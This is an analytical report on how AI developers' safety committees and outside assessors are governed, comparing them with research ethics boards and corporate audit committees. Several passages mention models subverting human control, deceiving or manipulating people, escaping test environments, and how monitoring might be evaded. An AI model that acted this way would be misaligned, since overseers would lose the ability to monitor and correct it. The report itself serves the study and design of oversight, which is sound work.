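A dissent about an AI model may also contain dangerous details. If a member objects because a certain phrasing gets requests past the protections against biological weapons, publishing the reason would help attackers. The record can leave out the method and keep the type of risk and the strength of the concern. OpenAI has a similar agreement with Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not for a finding to be redacted simply because it is unfavourable. The terms also allow Apollo to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

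Several kinds of partial disclosure would meet these objections, though each has a weakness:

| Arrangement | What it helps with | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the record after a delay | Guarded members, security details that go out of date | Five years is several generations of AI models |
| Seal the record but open it to a regulator | Security, publicity | The regulator has to read it |
| Publish vote counts without names | Pressure on individual members | In a small committee, outsiders can guess |

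Publishing transcripts after five years works better for interest rates than for AI. A transcript about interest rates is still informative by then, but few people would still be using a 2026 model when a committee's doubts about it came out. A six-month delay would leave time to patch many security flaws, and the transcript could still affect the next decision.

Sealed records are useful only if someone inspects them. The Food and Drug Administration can read any institutional review board's minutes, but it inspects few boards each year. A regulator would find it much easier to inspect a handful of AI developers, and the California Attorney General already deals with the OpenAI Foundation under the restructuring agreement.

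Vote counts protect members least when one of them is a known sceptic. If the SSC announced a four-to-one vote for a release, most people would assume, rightly or wrongly, that Christiano was the dissenter. Meta's Oversight Board has a better method for a small group. Its published decisions explain the minority's reasoning without identifying the members who hold that view, so readers can judge the argument and executives can't easily tell whom to blame.

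The most practical arrangement is probably for a safety committee to keep a full record with names that a regulator can inspect at any time, and to publish the vote count and the minority's reasons in general terms a few months after each decision. The Chinese evidence supports making at least some of this information public, because dissent there worked mainly through outsiders' reactions.

### What AI developers record

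No leading AI developer appears to publish how its safety committee members vote or what they disagree about. OpenAI comes closest in its written policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which commits the company to documenting the reports that go to the SAG and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. The framework has no equivalent of the IRB rule on votes and controverted issues, so a recommendation that passed by one vote could read the same as a unanimous one.

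Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make most decisions together, so publishing a tally of their two votes would not add much. A record of whether the officer ever refused something the chief executive wanted would be more useful. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI had to abandon such agreements in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported that departing employees risked losing their shares if they refused to sign.

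The SSC has treated even its past decisions as secret. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, "citing the confidentiality of its proceedings" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Six months later, the public learned that the committee had formally requested two delays, but only because Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*.

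Kolter's disclosure of the number caused no obvious harm, and a figure of that kind doesn't help attackers. The committee could have published it in 2025, and could now publish an annual count of approvals, delays and split votes. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to go further and disclose when and how the committee has used its powers. It has also asked for the Unanimous Written Consent, the resolution of the nonprofit's board that defines the committee's authority. Without that document, outsiders can't tell whether the committee has to vote formally or keep minutes.

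### The three dismissed researchers

A record of dissent protects a dissenter only if the company can't find another reason to dismiss them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has become the main test of how safe its staff feel to dissent, although it is far from clear that the company was punishing dissent.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Its sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) does not name. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed breaches of company procedures and broken trust (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). OpenAI later said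 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has published no details of what each person did.

The researchers describe three separate cases. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said publicly that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when Forlini asked. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still working out its rules for the investigation while he did it.

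Mikita Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep advanced models' reasoning readable by human monitors. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked to have the access removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't act. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

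All three deny leaking a story about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra models to The Information, a news site. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say nobody at the company ever raised it with them.

Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule in good faith, especially if the rule is changing from week to week, and a company with valuable secrets has to enforce such rules. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to publish its evidence. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but so far it has not, and in November it signed METR up as an outside assessor.

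Written permissions would have made at least Korbak's case easier to judge. If someone outside the research organisation had approved a dated list of what he could share with METR, either side could now cite it. In their letter, the researchers ask for something similar, a clear public statement of how employees may work with outside safety groups. They addressed the letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, none of which appears to have answered in public.

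### California's whistleblower law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred advanced AI developers from retaliating against some employees who report dangers. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other rules. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

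An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. This favours employees more than an ordinary lawsuit, in which the burden of proof stays mostly with the person suing.

The law also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for complaints to audit committees. The developer must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates. At least quarterly, it must also give a summary of reports to its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

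The law protects an employee's reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, one of the employee's managers and certain colleagues with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Even if Korbak had told METR about a real catastrophic danger, this part of the law would probably not have covered him.

An employee who writes to the SSC is less clearly protected. The committee's members are directors of the Foundation, not colleagues whose job is to investigate, and a court would have to decide whether they count as having authority over the company's staff. The quarterly summaries raise the same difficulty, because Kolter and Christiano are not on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter should still receive the summaries, since the memorandum entitles him to whatever the company regularly gives that board.

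The second ground for a protected report is also narrow. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes under the law, which for OpenAI is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. An employee who reports a breach of the stricter *Preparedness Framework*, such as one in testing a model that only staff use, might have to show that the breach was dangerous enough to qualify on the first ground. OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising in its employment contracts not to punish anyone who reports a breach of either framework to the SSC in good faith.

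## Outside auditors, regulators and the limits of the comparison

An employee can rely on such a promise only if a court would enforce it. A review body's powers likewise depend on what happens to a company that ignores them. Regulators have backed ethics boards and audit committees for decades, while AI developers' committees are backed by a mix of voluntary commitments, new laws and an agreement between OpenAI and two states.

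### The threat to a whole university

A university that wants federal money for research on human subjects must give the government a written assurance that it will follow the rules, including review by an IRB. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the US health department, can suspend that assurance and so stop federally funded studies across the institution. The Food and Drug Administration can also bar an IRB from approving new studies or disqualify it.

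In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The university's IRB had approved the study. On July 19, OHRP suspended almost all federally funded research on human subjects at Hopkins. It had found, among other failings, that IRB members didn't discuss most new proposals individually at a full meeting. Hopkins protested but submitted a corrective plan, and much of the research resumed within days. The university then added review boards and staff.

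A suspension like this stops the work of researchers who did nothing wrong, so the university's leaders have a strong reason to pay for a competent IRB. No AI developer faces a comparable penalty for having a weak committee. But OHRP acted only after a death, and its inspectors can check a board's paperwork much more easily than its judgement.

### The people behind an audit committee

An audit committee has more outside help than an AI developer's safety review body. An accounting firm examines the company's books each year and publishes an opinion on them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the largest accounting firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue the company, its executives and its directors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can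 go to prison. A stock exchange must delist a company that lacks a proper audit committee and doesn't correct the problem.

The SEC occasionally charges a committee member personally. In 2010 it charged Vasant Raval, former chair of the audit committee at the database company infoGROUP. The chief executive, Vinod Gupta, had charged the company about $9.5 million for private jet travel, a yacht and other personal expenses. Two internal auditors had taken their concerns to Raval, and the SEC alleged that he failed to act properly on them. Raval settled for $50,000 and a five-year ban from serving as a director or officer of a listed company. Gupta paid more than $7.4 million. The warning reached the committee, so the failure was in the second step of the three-step test.

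Such cases are rare, so most directors probably don't worry about them much. The evidence that inspecting auditors has an effect is better. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries whose governments kept PCAOB inspectors out. Firms that the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more control weaknesses, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Governments decided whether inspectors could enter, so the companies' choices are less likely to explain the difference.

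Even inspectors can lose their independence. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. Its staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. People also often move between AI developers and the organisations that assess them, so an assessor's plans for surprise tests could leak in the same way.

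### The White House Accord

The nearest American equivalent for AI developers is the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on September 29, 2026. The accord provides for four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee.

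This looks a lot like the system that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up for company accounts. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the government task force that deals with the companies, and he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. In early December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

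| Date | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

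Each company sets its own standards, which the auditors would presumably check, but it is due to hire the auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

The deadlines also include no test of whether an auditor or a committee is independent. Each company can therefore apply its own test, much as boards judged the independence of their audit committee members before 1999. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia already have audit committees that meet the stock exchanges' criteria, and could presumably give those committees the new job. The members would have none of the financial ties the exchanges forbid, but they might know very little about AI.

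Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but Congress created the PCAOB because it had the same concern about accountants. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the Accord's terms amounted to telling companies to "police yourselves".

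The administration chose this approach deliberately. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The framework may not stay voluntary, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. A voluntary version at least gives the companies time to learn what an AI audit should contain before the law specifies it.

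### State attorneys general

OpenAI also answers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because a charity controls it. Attorneys general supervise charities and can sue when directors misuse a charity's assets or neglect its purpose. California's memorandum with OpenAI also requires the company to meet with the attorney general's office and give it advance notice of certain changes. The attorney general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the memorandum's terms.

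These rights protect the SSC better than they protect the public from a particular model. If the OpenAI Foundation tried to weaken the committee's authority, the state would get advance notice and could sue. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level, and few lawsuits could stop a release that quickly. The attorney general's lawyers would also need technical experts to judge whether the committee had made a reasonable decision.

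Another limit is that a state can enforce only what the memorandum requires. The *OpenAI Report Card*, though critical of OpenAI, concludes that the Foundation has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent". The attorney general could still use the meetings to find out what the SSC knew before the attack on Hugging Face, which Not For Private Gain calls the most significant test yet of OpenAI's governance.

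### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe their internal governance practices and their approach to using outside assessors. The law doesn't require a committee, so a developer could comply by putting one executive in charge of safety governance. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before they passed the bill. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

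New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). However, the audits don't start until 2028.

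The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about internal oversight. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have a board committee or another suitable independent body oversee the most serious risks. They also agree to make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk management works. They must use independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

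Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which gives executives a reason to listen when a committee warns of a breach.

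### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, and an outsider can't learn that by testing a finished model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees.

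Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16 the company announced its first four embedded assessors. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for three of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the fourth. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training by trial, error and reward.

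| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
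| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and safety documents |

Goodfire differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less of a check on the company.

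Transluce published the conditions of its work at OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks there from early December. They accept no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI approves each person and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish the requests and any refusals.

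Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, and staff may be using those models months before anyone else.

The SSC receives the report without redactions. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to executives and the SSC. It can also approach the SSC directly. This gives the SSC evidence from people OpenAI doesn't employ, although managers still control what those people can examine.

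### Complaints about access

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

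An employee with a concern is therefore unlikely to reach Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Apollo can publish what an approved employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

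A sharper dispute began within three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six people would spend four months on training, testing and internal use. In December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted this as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

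OpenAI's interpretation has some support in its published terms, which offered Apollo "selected" models and versions for the first stage. But the terms also listed four claims for Apollo to assess, including whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, and nobody could test that claim using only one part of one training run. Outsiders know about the disagreement this early because Apollo negotiated the right to explain its working conditions publicly.

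The SSC could settle this dispute, as an audit committee does when its auditor and managers disagree. Its response would be one of the few visible tests of whose side it takes, but it has made no public statement.

### Choosing and paying the assessor

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much it can matter who picks an auditor. Factories there had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The remaining factories still hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

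The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much randomly assigning auditors contributed. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether a model would deceive its makers. But the experiment is still some of the strongest evidence available on auditors' independence, because the researchers, not the companies, decided which factories got the new system.

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own assessors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Yet Anthropic's chief executive had said publicly that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". The companies reasonably feared losing trade secrets to rivals, but one person who had dealt with them told Reuters that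 the information they want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles OpenAI set out in September include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly give companies this time so that attackers can't exploit an unrepaired flaw. The delay is harder to justify for a finding that the company's monitoring is poor, unless publishing the details would help someone evade that monitoring.

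Anthropic pledged embedded evaluators with employee-level access before OpenAI did. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can reject outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, so executives can't freely pick a lenient one if the trust uses this power. METR has published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development, and NPR reports that the assessment alarmed some people in the field. The alarm is at least some sign that Anthropic didn't control the conclusions.

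### Developers write their own rules

An auditor checks accounts against an outside board's standards, and an IRB applies federal regulations. An AI developer's committee mostly applies a policy the developer wrote and can change.

OpenAI has used this freedom. It called the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a "living document". That version tracked persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate what people believe, alongside risks such as hacking and biological weapons. The 2025 version dropped persuasion and introduced the rule that lets OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a competitor's release. OpenAI said it made the new version partly because safeguarding stronger models would need more planning and coordination.

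Both changes are defensible. Other policies may deal with persuasion better, and a company that holds back alone may achieve little. But the second version removed the threshold that a member could have cited when trying to stop a highly persuasive model.

Under SB 53, OpenAI must publish any material change to its *Frontier Governance Framework* within 30 days and explain why it made the change. It can break or rewrite its stricter, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* with less legal risk. This gives a developer a reason to put its ambitious promises in the voluntary document and keep them out of the legal one.

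Outside rules, by contrast, change too slowly. The main federal regulations on research with human subjects date from 1991, and their first major revision took effect in 2019. If AI developers had to use the same tests for 28 years, the tests would be useless for nearly all of that time.

Because managers are free to rewrite policies, they can weaken a veto that committee members can use only when a model crosses a threshold by moving the threshold. This makes a broader power more valuable, such as the SSC's authority to halt a release even when the thresholds would permit it. A committee also has good reason to demand a vote on any policy change, with dissents recorded.

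### One company to review

An accounting firm usually has hundreds of clients and can withstand losing one, but this doesn't guarantee that it will be strict. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, and still approved accounts that proved badly misleading. The partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did, and the members of an AI developer's committee are more like those partners than like the firm.

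Having one client also limits what members can learn. An IRB that reviews 200 studies a year can soon recognize a careless proposal. A committee that reviews ten models a year from one company can't compare them with any other company's work, and may come to accept that company's habits as normal.

Outside assessors who work with several developers could make the comparison. But Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but make those evaluators more dependent on one company and keep them from comparing its practices with a rival's. The rule would do less harm if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations, because METR could still have one team at OpenAI and another at Anthropic.

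An AI developer's safety committee reviews only one company, so it can't turn to another client as an accounting firm can. This makes outside appointment and money paid in advance more important for the committee than for the firm, and recusal much less useful.

### Failures that can't be reversed

Misleading accounts usually come to light within a few years. The company corrects them, a court may order compensation for shareholders, and researchers can count the restatements. People still suffer, as Enron's employees did when they lost their savings, but others can see from the record which committees performed badly.

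The worst AI failures could be too rare to measure in this way. Suppose one committee approves models that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a stricter one approves models that each have a 0.3% chance. After 20 releases, the first committee has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of a clean record, and the stricter one has a 94% chance (0.997²⁰), so outsiders can learn very little from a clean record about which committee they have.

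Lesser incidents are more informative. If models escaped from test environments 30 times as often as they caused catastrophes, the lax committee would see about six escapes in 20 releases and the strict one about two. Counting escapes helps compare the committees' catastrophic risk only if escapes and catastrophes have similar causes, and nobody knows yet whether they do. Even so, the potential value of these counts strengthens the case for requiring staff to report every escape to the committee.

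Punishment after the event is also less useful for AI developers than for listed companies. A $1 million fine or a shareholder lawsuit can't undo thousands of deaths, and a company that caused them might not survive to pay. It is therefore more important to have the power to stop a model before anyone uses it, even if the only users would be staff. Hospitals are a better comparison than listed companies, because an IRB also tries to prevent deaths. But a medical trial has few subjects, all of whom have agreed to take part, while a dangerous model could harm millions of people who never agreed to the risk.

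Many AI failures, however, are ordinary and correctable. If a model starts giving bad medical advice, a developer that runs it on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't recall the copies, so it would make sense for a committee to require more votes or more evidence before that kind of release.

### Releases every few weeks

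The largest American listed companies must file their annual reports within 60 days of the end of their financial year. Auditors know the deadline long in advance, and because all large companies face the same rule, none gains customers by having a quicker audit. Drug companies race one another, but they all need an IRB's approval, so none can get ahead by skipping it.

AI developers set their own release dates and can lose customers to a rival that moves first. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a volunteer director who needs a month to study the evidence would often still be reading about one model when the next arrived. Speed weakens any arrangement that relies on part-time members and occasional briefings. It also makes it more important to have a permanent staff, early access to test results and conditions fixed before training starts.

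If only OpenAI's committee delays a dangerous model, OpenAI may lose customers to Google or Anthropic, and its executives can argue that the delay makes the public no safer. A law requiring every developer to wait for a review would mostly remove that argument. The Accord covers six companies, but not Microsoft or Amazon, and a company that signed can still go ahead without its auditor's report.

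The embedded assessments are slow by this standard. Transluce's six-week assessment ends in mid-January 2027 and Apollo's four-month assessment in about mid-March, and both will still have to write up their final results. By then OpenAI may have replaced the models they examined. OpenAI calls these assessments a first phase, and Transluce expects a broader one in early 2027. An assessor's findings could affect a release only if the assessor were already in place when staff began training the model and had the right to send the SSC interim results before it voted.
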